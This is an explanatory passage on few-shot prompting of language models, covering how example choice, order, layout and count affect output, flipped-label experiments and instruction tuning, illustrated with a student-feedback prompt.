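Brown and colleagues had left open whether examples teach GPT-3 a task or only cue one it can already do. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, argued that examples often only cue it. In translation, their test case, a handful of sentence pairs contains only a tiny part of French vocabulary and grammar, so nearly everything the model needs must already be in its weights. The examples indicate which task to do and what the answer should look like. Reynolds and McDonell called this task location, and it is close to what Pan and colleagues later called task recognition. If examples do nothing more, any other text that identifies the task equally well should work just as well.

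They tried this on Babbage and Curie, two smaller versions of GPT-3, with a standard set of French sentences. Besides OpenAI's original format, they used a "simple colon" prompt, which gave the word "French", a colon and the sentence, then "English" and another colon. A third prompt introduced a French phrase and continued, "The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English". The scores are in BLEU, which measures how much a translation's wording overlaps with that of a human translation, and higher scores are better.

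| Prompt | Examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| OpenAI's format | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple colon | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Simple colon | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Simple colon | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Masterful translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On Curie, the colon prompt without examples beat OpenAI's format with ten. On Babbage it did slightly worse, though the masterful translator prompt beat both. Ten examples added 9.2 points to OpenAI's format on both models, but only 0.6 and 0.1 to the colon prompt. A clearer layout apparently gave most of the benefit that the examples had provided.

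A single example lowered the colon prompt's score by more than five points. Reynolds and McDonell concluded from the outputs that the model was treating the example's content as relevant to the next sentence, as if both belonged to one story.

Reynolds and McDonell measured only this one task, for lack of time and money. No prompt in the table scored as high as the 36.4 and 38.3 that OpenAI had published for 64 examples, with models that were probably the same sizes. The two sets of scores are hard to compare, though, because Reynolds and McDonell could not run 64 examples through OpenAI's service, and their one-example scores were well below the published ones. Their results show that a good description can match ten examples, but not that examples are unnecessary.

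Translation suits their argument unusually well because people agree on what the word means. But if training has tied "give feedback on this paragraph" to error correction, that is the task the instruction will locate. A fuller description might locate something better. Reynolds and McDonell also suggested describing a task indirectly, through a familiar figure or situation. For example, they expected a staged conversation between a teacher and a student to produce patient, corrective explanations more reliably than a list of those qualities. Similarly, a prompt for feedback could ask for the comment an experienced writing teacher would leave in the margin. The result would depend on what the model associates with writing teachers, many of whom comment on sentence openings.

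They themselves preferred examples for some tasks, such as those that need an unusual format or are easier to demonstrate than to describe. GPT-3 was a base model, whereas instruction-tuned models respond to plain requests, which makes familiar tasks even easier to locate with words.

### Examples and stronger models

There is evidence that even correct examples can do harm with instruction-tuned models. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested several generations of open-weight models, from Llama 2 to Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. In the main experiment, each prompt held 32 labelled sentences from film reviews and an explicit instruction to answer only "positive" or "negative". They then replaced between a quarter and all of the examples with edited versions that were still correctly labelled. For instance, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful"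 became "I can't say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful", and its label changed from positive to negative.

Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell in every model family, sometimes below the score with no examples. Qiu and colleagues think the edited examples made reversal so prominent that the models began to apply it to sentences that contained none. As a control, they replaced examples with neutral facts, such as that the sun rises in the east, to test whether any disruption would have the same effect. They concluded that the models had not simply failed to identify the task.

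The same thing happened in logic puzzles when the researchers added distracting facts to the examples, and in maths problems when they added irrelevant numbers, such as the weight of marbles that only needed counting. The harm was greater for smaller models and harder tasks.

They define the usefulness of an example by what happens when it is removed:

```
usefulness of example i = error rate without i − error rate with i
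```

Suppose a prompt with five examples gives an error rate of 20%, and removing the fourth example lowers it to 17% (invented figures). The fourth example's usefulness is then −3 percentage points, even if the example is correct. Its usefulness also depends on the new cases the model is given. An excellent comment on a lab report could help the model with other lab reports but make it worse with letters.

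Qiu and colleagues deliberately made their examples unlike the test cases, so their results don't show that well-matched examples are worse than none. However, DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that few-shot prompts lowered the performance of its reasoning model R1. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written for models such as o3 and o4-mini, advises developers to try without examples first and add a few if the output has complex requirements. It says the examples should match the instructions very closely, because a discrepancy may produce poor results. OpenAI now files this guide under its legacy documentation.

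One possible reason is that a reasoning model works out a method before it answers, and an example may replace that method with a worse one. Similarly, Anthropic has observed that a general instruction to think thoroughly often leads to better reasoning than a step-by-step plan written by a person.

But examples can still help strong models. Matsutani and colleagues found that examples raised the accuracy of all three Qwen3 models on the fruit-grid puzzle, which is much less familiar than a maths problem. Anthropic advises that examples also work when Claude thinks before answering, and suggests that each one include the problem, the method and the expected answer. According to Google's *Thinking prompting guide*, examples can make its thinking models more accurate too, but the guide's illustration is less convincing. After two examples whose answers are just "Mount Everest" and "Pacific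 Ocean", the model gives the world's longest river as "Amazon River". This matches the format of the examples, but most reference works give the Nile as the longest river.

The evidence that examples hurt comes mainly from tasks with a checkable answer. A maths problem already defines success, so an example can add little except a method or an answer format, and a strong model may already have a better method. A developer can also run a few hundred problems with and without examples and keep whichever prompt scores higher.

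Feedback on a draft has no single correct answer, and asking a model for a useful comment doesn't tell it what a particular teacher considers useful. However capable the model is, it can't work out from the draft that she never writes more than three sentences or that she dislikes the word "persuasive". Examples of her comments can supply that information, so better models weaken the case for examples much less in matters of style and judgement than in maths. The model may still learn only something narrow from the examples, such as the three-sentence limit, and nothing about how she chooses what to comment on.

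### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google advise

In early December 2026, Anthropic's guide to its then-current models, including Claude Fable 5.2, recommended examples as one of the most reliable ways to control the format, tone and structure of Claude's output. Anthropic also credited examples with improving accuracy and consistency. Its endorsement was stronger in mid-2024, when it called examples a "secret weapon" and told developers that more of them meant better performance.

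OpenAI's latest guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, also current in early December, has no advice on few-shot prompting. To change the model's writing, it offers paragraphs of instructions for developers to paste in, including one about considering who will read a message and what background they lack. It recommends a reference only for visual work, where some details are hard to put into words. *Using GPT-6*, for the preceding models, also uses instructions to change style, including a list of stock phrases to avoid.

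That guide also warns that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive than earlier models to information in its context, so unclear or conflicting guidance in a file may make it stop work early. The warning is about files of instructions, but examples that contradict the instructions could plausibly cause trouble too.

However, OpenAI's general prompting guide, which used GPT-5.6 in its samples in August 2026, still has a section on examples. The guide's sample prompt includes both a rule to answer with one word from a list of three and three example product reviews, one for each possible answer.

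Google gives conflicting advice on whether examples need instructions. In July 2026, it was advising developers to include examples in every prompt and telling them they could remove the instructions if the examples were clear enough. That advice is in a guide to Gemini 3, which is no longer the newest generation. In its cloud documentation, Google tells developers always to accompany examples with clear instructions, because otherwise the model may pick up unintended patterns. The cloud advice is safer for feedback, as Google's own snow prompt shows. Its two examples fit both "choose the shorter explanation" and "choose the shorter explanation if both are correct", and a developer would rarely want the first.

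The companies disagree most about whether to start with examples. Google's Gemini guide recommends including them by default, while OpenAI's advice for reasoning models is to try a prompt without them first and add them if needed. None of these pages gives test results to support its advice on examples, so a developer should treat it as a first guess and compare prompts on the actual task.

### Choosing for the library paragraph

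An undated help page from OpenAI sets out an order that also suits feedback: try without examples, then with a few, and fine-tune only if neither works. Take the thirteen-year-old who wants the head teacher to keep the school library open until five, and whose paragraph lists its quiet tables, computers and nine thousand books. The first prompt is an instruction:

```
You will receive a thirteen-year-old's draft and its purpose.
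Write one comment for the student.
Comment on whatever most stops the draft from doing its job.
Mention grammar or style only where it makes the meaning unclear.
The student will revise alone, so suggest one change.
```

This covers scope, priority, an exception and a reason. The only categories of feedback it names are grammar and style, which it limits, since a fuller list could steer the comments by itself. Suppose the model replies as follows (all the replies and examples here are invented):

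> Your argument would be stronger if it addressed your audience's concerns. The head teacher may worry about staffing, so you could, for example, suggest that teachers take turns supervising.

The subject is well chosen, but the comment sounds as if it were meant for an adult, it mentions nothing the student wrote, and it gives away the solution, which was the interesting part. Words might fix two of these faults, so the developer adds "Refer to something in the draft" and "Leave the student something to work out". The next reply obeys both:

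> You mention that the library has nine thousand books. How might the head teacher's perspective on supervision affect the persuasiveness of your argument?

Few thirteen-year-olds would know what to do with that. The developer could add "use simple, friendly language", and it is worth one try, but "friendly" might just produce exclamation marks. The right tone is easier to show:

```
<examples>
  <example>
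    <input>Purpose: ask the bus company for a later bus.
    The last bus goes at half past four but football ends at five.
    Last week I walked home in the rain and my boots got ruined.</input>
    <output>Your poor boots. The bus company will want to know whether
    anyone else would get on at five. Who could you ask?</output>
  </example>
  <example>
    <input>Purpose: explain to your class how bats find food.
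    Bats are blind, so they squeak and listen for the echo. The echo
    comes back sooner if the moth is close.</input>
    <output>I understood the part about the echo straight away. Bats can
    see, though, so look up how well and then fix your first
    sentence.</output>
  </example>
</examples>
```

The two example comments are written in the same manner, but one is about what the reader needs to know and the other is about a factual mistake. Only one ends with a question. Neither draft is about a library, so the model can't reuse a comment word for word. The instructions stay in the prompt because two examples can't show when to mention grammar. Both comments follow those instructions.

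The developer then runs the full prompt on several new drafts of different kinds. If the tone is right but the model keeps asking how many other people are affected, it is copying the bus example, and the developer should replace that example or add a different one. If the tone is right but the model still comments on sentence openings, the examples have changed its tone but not what it chooses to comment on. More examples of the same tone are then unlikely to help, and the developer should revisit the line about priorities or find examples where the obvious comment on style would have been the wrong choice.

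## Choosing, ordering and counting the examples

The prompt for the library paragraph ended up with two examples, a letter about a late bus and an explanation of how bats find food. A school that has kept several years of marked work could choose from hundreds of examples. Its choice affects the model's comments, and the order, layout and number of examples can affect them too.

### Examples similar to the new input

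One way to choose is to look for past inputs that resemble the new one. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, automated this with a sentence encoder, a small language model that turns a text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The method has four steps:

1. Encode the input of every stored example.
2. Encode the new input.
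3. Find the stored inputs whose numbers are closest to those of the new one.
4. Put those examples in the prompt, closest first, followed by the new input.

On 100 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, GPT-3 got 46% right when given the ten examples that an encoder rated closest to each question, and 31% with the ten farthest. On the full test set, it got 40.0% with the 64 closest examples and 28.6% with 64 random ones. But on TriviaQA, choosing examples with the same encoder did slightly worse than choosing at random (57.5% against 59.2%). An encoder with extra training in comparing sentences reached 62.4%, so the results depend on what the encoder treats as similar.

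Some of the gain came from facts in the examples. For a question about which garden inspired the Mughal Gardens in Delhi, a retrieved example contained the answer, the Persian style. However, returning the closest example's answer scored only 24.0% on Natural Questions, so GPT-3 was doing more than copying.

Similarity of subject is probably the wrong basis for choosing feedback examples. The stored draft closest in subject to the library letter might be a report on the history of libraries. The bus letter has a different subject but the same weakness as the library letter, since neither writer has considered what the reader needs to know. A developer could compare short descriptions of each draft's purpose and main weakness instead of the drafts themselves, but somebody would first have to identify the new draft's main weakness, which is about half the work of giving feedback.

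### Variety and difficulty

The examples most similar to a new input are often similar to each other too. Suppose a new draft is a letter that makes a request and supports it with figures. The school has two similar letters without figures and one report full of them. Ranking by similarity may pick both letters. Set selection picks examples that together cover as much of the new input as possible. It starts with the best single example, then adds whichever one covers most of what is still missing, so it would pick one letter and the report.

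Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*, compared the two methods on tasks in simulated apps. The model completed 64.9% of the tasks with two examples ranked separately and 65.8% with two chosen as a set. The tasks came in groups of three variations, and the share of groups it completed in full rose from 50.0% to 53.6%. This is weak evidence for variety, because the gains amount to one or two of the 168 tasks and two of the 56 groups.

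There is less evidence on how difficult the examples should be. Adding distracting facts and shuffling the premises in all eight of Qiu and colleagues' logic-puzzle examples barely changed Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on easy puzzles, but lowered it from 57.8% to 51.9% on hard ones. The much larger Gemma-4-31B lost about one percentage point on the hard puzzles. But other kinds of difficulty can make an example more informative, as when a draft's obvious fault is not its most important one.

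It is hard to predict which examples will work. In *Activation-Based Active Learning for In-Context Learning*, Osman, Merrett and Middleton (2026) tested about 1,000 candidate examples per dataset, one at a time, mostly on models with three billion parameters. Accuracy varied widely, and some examples led to lower accuracy than using none. They hoped that statistics of the model's internal activity would identify the good examples, but no correlation with accuracy was stronger than 0.33. Trying the examples on practice inputs is slower but more reliable.

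### Correct examples that lower accuracy

Qiu and colleagues used examples from film reviews that had been edited to reverse their meaning and labelled correctly. Their results show how much even correct examples can reduce accuracy. The table gives the percentage accuracy with no examples, 32 ordinary examples and 32 edited examples. The last three columns are from a second test, in which the reviews to be classified had also been edited.

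| Model | Ordinary reviews, no examples | Ordinary reviews, ordinary examples | Ordinary reviews, edited examples | Edited reviews, no examples | Edited reviews, ordinary examples | Edited reviews, edited examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 56.9 | 93.6 | 48.0 | 88.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 66.0 | 93.6 | 62.6 | 85.6 |
| Gemma-4-2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 83.2 | 52.7 | 46.1 | 28.8 |
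| Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 84.5 | 46.1 | 93.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 97.3 | 99.9 | 99.9 |

On ordinary reviews, the edited examples lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy to near chance but had almost no effect on Gemma-4-31B's. Replacing the reviews with neutral facts lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy only to 95.1%.

Ordinary examples can do just as much harm, as the last three columns show. On edited reviews, they lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score from 84.5% to 46.1%, whereas edited examples raised it to 93.9%. For most of these models, the problem was a mismatch between the examples and the new cases. Gemma-4-2B is an exception, because edited examples made it worse on both kinds of review.

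In Qiu and colleagues' explanation, the harm depends on how much weight the model gives each example, with all the weights adding up to 1:

```
influence of mismatched examples = sum of their weights
```

If one of five examples is a mismatch and all have equal weight, its influence is 20%. If it comes last and the last example has half the total weight, its influence is 50%, though the examples are the same. The weights are idealised, and the researchers didn't measure them.

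With 28 of the 32 examples edited, Llama-2-7B scored 58.1% when the four ordinary examples came first and 70.1% when they came last, as one would expect if later examples had more weight. Llama-3.1-8B showed the opposite pattern, scoring 92.8% when they came first and 85.2% when they came last.

A school could create a similar mismatch by taking all its examples from weak first drafts. Even if every comment were right for its draft, the prompt could lead a model to look for missing basics in a polished essay.

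### Order and balance

Four examples can be arranged in 24 orders. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tried all 24 on film reviews with GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. Some orders gave more than 85% accuracy and others about 50%, which is no better than guessing. One order scored 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 model and 51.6% with the next largest. More examples raised accuracy but left large differences between orders.

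Most of the bad orders led the model to give one label far too often. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) traced this to GPT-3 favouring answers that were frequent in the prompt, answers near the end of it, and words common in its training text. When three positive reviews came before one negative review, a small GPT-3 model labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative, so the last example outweighed the majority. Swapping the two examples in another prompt lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%.

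The same effect appeared in tasks that don't limit answers to a fixed list of labels. On factual questions with four examples in the prompt, half of the small model's answers repeated one of the example answers, although a repeat was correct for only a quarter of the questions.

This makes it harder to tell whether examples have broadened a model's idea of feedback. If the last example contains a question about the reader and so does the next comment, the model may only be repeating the most recent kind of answer. An easy check is to move that example to the front and run the same drafts again. If the comments change to match the new last example, they depend more on the prompt than on the draft.

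### Correcting the pull towards one answer

Zhao and colleagues also devised a correction called contextual calibration, which uses an input with no content to measure how strongly the prompt favours each label. Their illustration had one negative and one positive example. The probabilities below for the real review are invented.

1. Put "N/A" where the new review would go. A model with no bias would give each label 50%. GPT-3 gave Positive 61.8%, which leaves 38.2% for Negative.
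2. Run the same prompt on a real review. Suppose GPT-3 gives Positive 58% and Negative 42%, so its uncorrected answer is Positive.
3. Divide each probability by the one for "N/A":

```
Positive: 0.58 / 0.618 = 0.94
Negative: 0.42 / 0.382 = 1.10
```

4. Choose the label with the higher result, which is now Negative.

With two labels, this is the same as moving the cut-off for Positive from 50% to 61.8%. The review made Positive less likely than an empty input did, so it counts as evidence for Negative.

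Zhao and colleagues averaged the results of three empty inputs. With four examples, calibration raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy at sorting news stories by topic from 61.0% to 85.9%. On film reviews, where the model already scored 93.6%, calibration added less than a percentage point. Lu and colleagues found that calibrated prompts were more accurate, but their accuracy still varied a lot with the order of the examples. According to the survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), a later method replaces "N/A" with random words from the task's own texts, and both versions can misjudge the bias when an input has several sentences.

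Feedback is free text, so a developer has no short list of labels whose probabilities they could divide. For free text, Zhao and colleagues corrected only the first token, which gives little indication of what a comment is about. A developer could still use a neutral input by submitting the same short, competent draft, with no obvious weakness, several times and changing the examples in the prompt each time. If the feedback always includes a question about the reader, that question probably isn't a response to the draft.

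### Order in newer models

In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of order on newer models with half a billion to 27 billion parameters, and on GPT-5-nano, a small version of GPT-5. They drew ten sets of examples for each dataset and tried each set in ten orders. Accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points when the order changed and 2.3 when the examples changed. Two random orders would therefore typically differ by two or three points, far less than the extremes Lu and colleagues found. Order mattered slightly more than the choice of examples for GPT-5-nano, but less on maths problems with free-form answers. They did not test the full-size GPT-5 or any Claude models.

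Li and colleagues also searched for good orders. For classification, trying 16 to 32 random orders on practice inputs was enough to reach 98% of the accuracy of the best order they had tried. About 250 practice inputs, separate from the final test, were enough. The best order for one maths dataset was no better than average on another.

Late examples can still have extra influence. *SMMILE* (2025), a set of medical problems with images, includes 69 problems in which at least one example has the same answer as the new question. Moving that example to different positions in the prompt showed that models were biased towards later examples.

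Few schools have 250 drafts with an agreed best comment for each. An easier precaution is to try the examples in three or four orders and distrust any improvement that appears in only one.

### Formatting

The labels and punctuation around the examples can matter too. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, kept the examples and their order fixed and changed only spacing, separators, capital letters and the style of numbering. These two layouts, for instance, mean the same thing:

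```
Passage: <text> || Answer: <text>

PASSAGE - <text>
ANSWER - <text>
```

One study tested ten prompt layouts on each of 53 tasks. The median gap between the best and worst layout was 7.5 points, and the largest, for Llama-2-13B, was 76. On GPT-3.5, with more layouts, the median gap was 6.4 points and the largest was 56. The gaps persisted with larger models, more examples and instruction tuning. Unreadable answers can't explain them, because the main scoring method took whichever permitted label the model ranked highest.

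A layout that suited one model often didn't suit another. When either Llama-2-13B or Llama-2-70B beat the other by at least two points in one layout, there was a 14% chance that it would lose by at least two points in a different layout.

These models date from 2023 or earlier, and the gaps may be smaller in current ones. It still makes sense to use the same layout for every example and the new input, and to keep it fixed when comparing two prompts. Otherwise, an improvement that seems to come from a better example may come from a change in punctuation.

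### How many examples

The gains can level off quickly, as Zhao and colleagues' results for the largest GPT-3 model show. The figures are accuracy in per cent, without calibration.

| Task | No examples | 1 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 labels | 71.6 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 95.6 |
| General topics, 14 labels | 22.0 | 79.3 | 84.6 | 82.3 |
| News topics, 4 labels | 43.9 | 62.1 | 61.0 | 79.1 |
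| Types of question, 6 labels | 47.4 | 57.7 | 60.2 | 45.6 |

For classifying film reviews and general topics, one example gave most of the benefit, probably because it showed what the labels looked like. For classifying questions by type, accuracy fell by almost 15 points when the number of examples rose from four to eight. Zhao and colleagues chose the examples at random without balancing the labels, so the drop may be due to which examples they added rather than how many.

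Adding more examples keeps helping for longer when each one contributes something new. Liu and colleagues found that three examples were enough for film reviews, but accuracy on Natural Questions, where facts in the examples could help with the answer, kept improving as they went from five examples towards 64. For feedback on drafts, it probably helps to add examples that show new kinds of draft.

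With GPT-3's small context window, Liu and colleagues could fit only two examples in the prompt when the task was to describe a table in words. Prompts can now hold hundreds, which can sometimes overcome a prior that a handful of examples leaves intact. However, the developer still pays for every token:

```
extra input tokens = requests × examples per request × tokens per example
```

If a draft and its comment take 300 tokens, five examples add 1.5 million tokens over 1,000 requests, and 200 examples add 60 million. An extra example is worth keeping only if it improves the comments on practice drafts.

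### Examples for agents

An agent is a model that uses software to carry out a task in several steps. In a common set-up called ReAct, each step has a thought (a note about what to do next), an action (a command to an app) and an observation (the app's response). An example for an agent can therefore be a sequence of steps, known as a trajectory.

Few organisations have a stock of trajectories, so Gupta and colleagues had a model produce them. They gave GPT-4o 147 practice tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of nine apps for email, shopping, payments and the like. A program checked the results. The researchers kept the successful trajectories and used them as examples when GPT-4o retried the tasks it had failed, which eventually gave them trajectories for 141 tasks. They then tested GPT-4o on 168 new tasks.

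| Trajectories in the prompt | Tasks completed | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 21.9 |
| One written by a person, the same every time | 50.6% | 14.6 |
| One of GPT-4o's own, chosen at random | 58.9% | 14.8 |
| One of GPT-4o's own, from the most similar task | 64.0% | 13.4 |
| Two of GPT-4o's own, chosen as a set | 65.8% | 11.5 |

Even a randomly chosen trajectory from GPT-4o worked better than the human-written one, which simplified how an agent works. Adding a second trajectory improved on the best one-trajectory result by less than two points. Each additional trajectory also added roughly 100,000 tokens per task, because an agent processes the whole prompt again at every step.

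Gupta and colleagues also tried snippets of one or two steps. After each of the agent's thoughts, they searched the stored trajectories for a similar thought and copied the steps around it into the prompt. Whole trajectories stayed near the start of the prompt throughout the task. A snippet went at the end, after the record of the agent's work so far, and stayed only for the next step. This placement uses the model's bias towards recent text. Snippets added very little text to the prompt and generally helped, though less than whole trajectories. Adding them to the two trajectories chosen as a set brought no further gain.

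Examples also helped on harder tasks with apps that appeared in none of the trajectories. GPT-4o completed 38.7% of these tasks with two selected trajectories, compared with 33.6% with the one written by a person. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so newer models may gain less.

If the task is giving a student feedback, a trajectory could show an agent opening the assignment sheet and reading the student's previous draft before it writes anything. The finished comment alone wouldn't show those steps.

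### Symptoms and likely causes

Most of these symptoms can have more than one cause, so it helps to change one thing at a time and rerun the same drafts. The rows on wording and length are inferences from how examples convey format, not results from a particular experiment.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Comments reuse phrases from an example | The new draft is very similar to that example, or several examples share the phrase | Use a draft on another subject, or vary the wording |
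| Every comment is the same length | All the example comments are about that length | Include a short comment and a longer one, each suited to its draft |
| One answer or kind of comment appears too often | It is the most common one in the examples, or the last | Balance the examples, move the last one, and test a neutral draft |
| Comments improve on some drafts but become worse than with no examples on others | The examples represent only one kind of draft | Add the missing kind, or choose examples separately for each draft |
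| Results change when the examples change places | The model is sensitive to order | Compare several orders on practice drafts |
| Scores change after a small edit to the layout | The model is sensitive to format | Use one layout throughout and compare prompts only within it |
| Extra examples raise the cost but not the quality | They repeat what the others already show | Remove them one at a time |
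| An agent starts well but goes wrong at a later step | The relevant part of the example is too far back in the prompt | Add a short snippet just before that step |

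## Getting a model to act against what it has learned

A prompt works most easily when it asks for something close to what the model would have done anyway. Feedback on writing may be harder, because if training has given a model the habit of correcting sentences, a teacher's examples have to overcome that habit as well as show what to do instead. Researchers have studied this kind of conflict mainly with flipped labels, which are example answers they deliberately reverse.

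### The flipped-label test

Here is a small flipped-label prompt, with invented reviews:

```
Review: The plot goes nowhere.
Label: positive
Review: I laughed from start to finish.
Label: negative
Review: A tender, beautifully acted film.
Label:
```

A model that relies on its prior will label the last review positive, and a model that follows the examples will label it negative. Researchers usually mark the answers against the true labels, so following the examples lowers the score. With two labels, guessing gives about 50%, and only a score well below that shows the model has reversed its answers. A model that scores 90% with correct examples should score 10% if it reverses every answer. This test doesn't work with random labels, because they contain no rule to follow.

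In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues ran the test on five families of models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, which has up to 540 billion parameters. They used six two-label tasks, such as judging sentiment and detecting hate speech. Each prompt held 32 examples, and the researchers raised the share of flipped labels from 0% to 100%.

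The small models' scores stayed fairly flat and often remained above 50% even when every label was wrong. The large models' scores fell much further. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 dropped from 90.3% to 22.5%, while reversing all its answers would have given 9.7%. The researchers concluded that the ability to override a prior emerges with scale. This is surprising in one way, since larger models presumably have stronger priors.

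The line between small and large models is less clear than this suggests. The biggest GPT-3 model has 175 billion parameters, but its score only fell to about chance, so Wei, Wei and colleagues counted it as small. OpenAI had not published the size of text-davinci-002. Differences in training could therefore explain some of the apparent effect of size.

A model can also follow the labels in a prompt without having learned a rule. Ming Liu's *In-Context Fixation* (2026) gave six base models eight short descriptions of animals, all labelled "cat", and then a description of a dog. The models preferred "dog" to "cat" at most 12% of the time, compared with 51% to 86% when the example labels were balanced. Qwen3-8B preferred "dog" 42% of the time when seven of the eight labels were "cat", but 0% when all eight were. In one of the smaller models, the middle layers represented the right answer almost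 every time, but the later layers overrode it.

This kind of copying can't explain text-davinci-002's result, though. A model that repeats one label on a balanced set of reviews scores 50%. To score 22.5%, a model has to tell good reviews from bad ones and give the opposite label.

### Whether small models can do it

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, argued that small models cannot flip their labels at all. He tested eight open models with one to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks, using up to eight examples. His main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero for every model on every task. He defines the rate, for prompts with flipped examples, as:

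```
override rate = P(answer = true label AND answer = flipped label)
```

No answer can meet both conditions, because it would have to match both the true label and the flipped label. For a favourable review, the true label is positive and the flipped label is negative, so the model can match only one. On tasks with three or four labels, Krishna Kumar replaced each label with the next one, so the true and flipped labels still differed. The override rate is therefore zero by definition, whether a model reverses every answer perfectly or ignores the examples, and it is no evidence of what models can do.

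Elsewhere he describes the rate as the share of answers that are correct under the inverted rule. That share would be informative, and he reports it under another name. With eight flipped examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the flipped label for 52.6% of the film reviews in SST-2 and 51.6% of those in IMDB.

Both figures are near chance, so the model had not reliably learned the reversed rule. But the examples still changed its answers a great deal. Without examples, it classified 90.4% of the SST-2 reviews correctly, so fewer than one in ten of its answers matched the flipped label. With eight examples, more than half of its answers matched it.

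The table gives the model's percentage accuracy on SST-2 as the number of flipped examples grows. Lower scores mean the model followed the examples more often.

| Model | No examples | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 90.5 | 78.5 | 83.4 | 66.4 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 90.4 | 86.6 | 76.4 | 68.6 | 47.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.8 | 92.3 | 78.3 | 64.7 | 52.1 |
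| Gemma-3-12B | 89.6 | 90.1 | 85.0 | 73.0 | 63.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 94.1 | 87.0 | 87.9 | 84.8 | 81.6 |

The base version of Llama-3.1-8B followed the flipped labels on 62.6% of the reviews, a partial reversal. Mistral-7B did about the same on IMDB, with an accuracy of 37.0%. Most scores in the table were still falling steeply when the experiment stopped at eight examples, a quarter of the number Wei, Wei and colleagues used. The results show that eight examples are usually too few for these models, but not how the models would behave with 30.

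Other recent work suggests that the tendency to follow flipped labels increases gradually with model size, without a sharp limit. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that models with just over a billion parameters learned flipped labels on some tasks and improved as they were given more examples. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, compared models of different sizes from one family and found that the tendency to follow flipped labels rose between 0.6 and eight billion parameters.

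Gao and Gao also traced how base models use example labels. In the middle layers, some attention heads add the class of each example sentence to the internal state of the label that follows it. When the model reaches the new sentence, other heads attend to labels stored with the same class and copy them to the output. When the labels are ordinary words such as "positive", this mechanism explains how the examples influence the answer, while the influence of the words' usual meaning comes from elsewhere in the network. A model that has fully picked up the reversed rule could therefore still score near 50%, if the two influences are about equally strong.

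### What instruction tuning does to a prior

Wei, Wei and colleagues compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM, the same model after instruction tuning. With every label flipped, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, but Flan-PaLM's did not fall below chance at any size. They concluded that instruction tuning strengthens a model's prior, or at least the model's reliance on it.

Instruction tuning made Flan-PaLM worse at following a rule that contradicted the labels' meaning, but better at learning one when the labels had no meaning of their own. When the researchers replaced the labels with arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar", the eight-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM beat the PaLM model of the same size by 9.6 points.

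The conclusion comes from comparing only one pair of model families. Text-davinci-002, which readily reversed its answers, belongs to OpenAI's instruction-tuned InstructGPT family. The researchers left that family out of the comparison because they could not tell how else it differed from GPT-3.

Krishna Kumar's results cover a second pair, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. With eight flipped examples, the base model followed them more often than the tuned model on four of the five two-label tasks. The gap was largest on hate speech, where accuracy against the correct labels was 34.6% for the base model and 53.7% for the tuned one. The exception was a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing.

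Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, looked for the same effect on more natural tasks. For example, a model might see a few of a person's survey answers and have to predict how that person will answer another question. General knowledge helps little here because the model has to adjust to one individual. Across three model families, the instruction-tuned version was significantly less accurate than the base version in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in seven. On general tests of ability, where examples mostly draw out what a model already knows, instruction tuning helped in eight of 24 comparisons and hurt in two.

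This is closer to a teacher's problem than flipped labels are, since the model also has to learn her preferences from a few cases. Sorensen and colleagues tested free text too, and the tuned models assigned lower probability to the actual text in 117 of 144 comparisons. That result is harder to interpret, because a tuned model tends to concentrate its probability on a few phrasings and can score badly merely because it would have worded the same point differently.

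### Training on arbitrary labels

If instruction tuning weakens a model's attention to example labels, further training might restore it. Jerry Wei, Le Hou and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*. They trained Flan-PaLM on prompts built from 22 classification datasets, with the instructions removed and the labels replaced by arbitrary symbols. A prompt might label one group of reviews "foo" and the other "bar" without mentioning sentiment, leaving the model to infer the rule from the examples. The researchers drew from about 30,000 symbols so the model could not learn a fixed meaning for any of them.

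They then tested the models on flipped labels, which had not appeared in training. They flipped the test answers too, so a high score means the model followed the examples. Symbol tuning raised the average score by 26.5 points for the 8-billion-parameter model, 33.7 for the 62-billion model and 34.0 for the 540-billion model.

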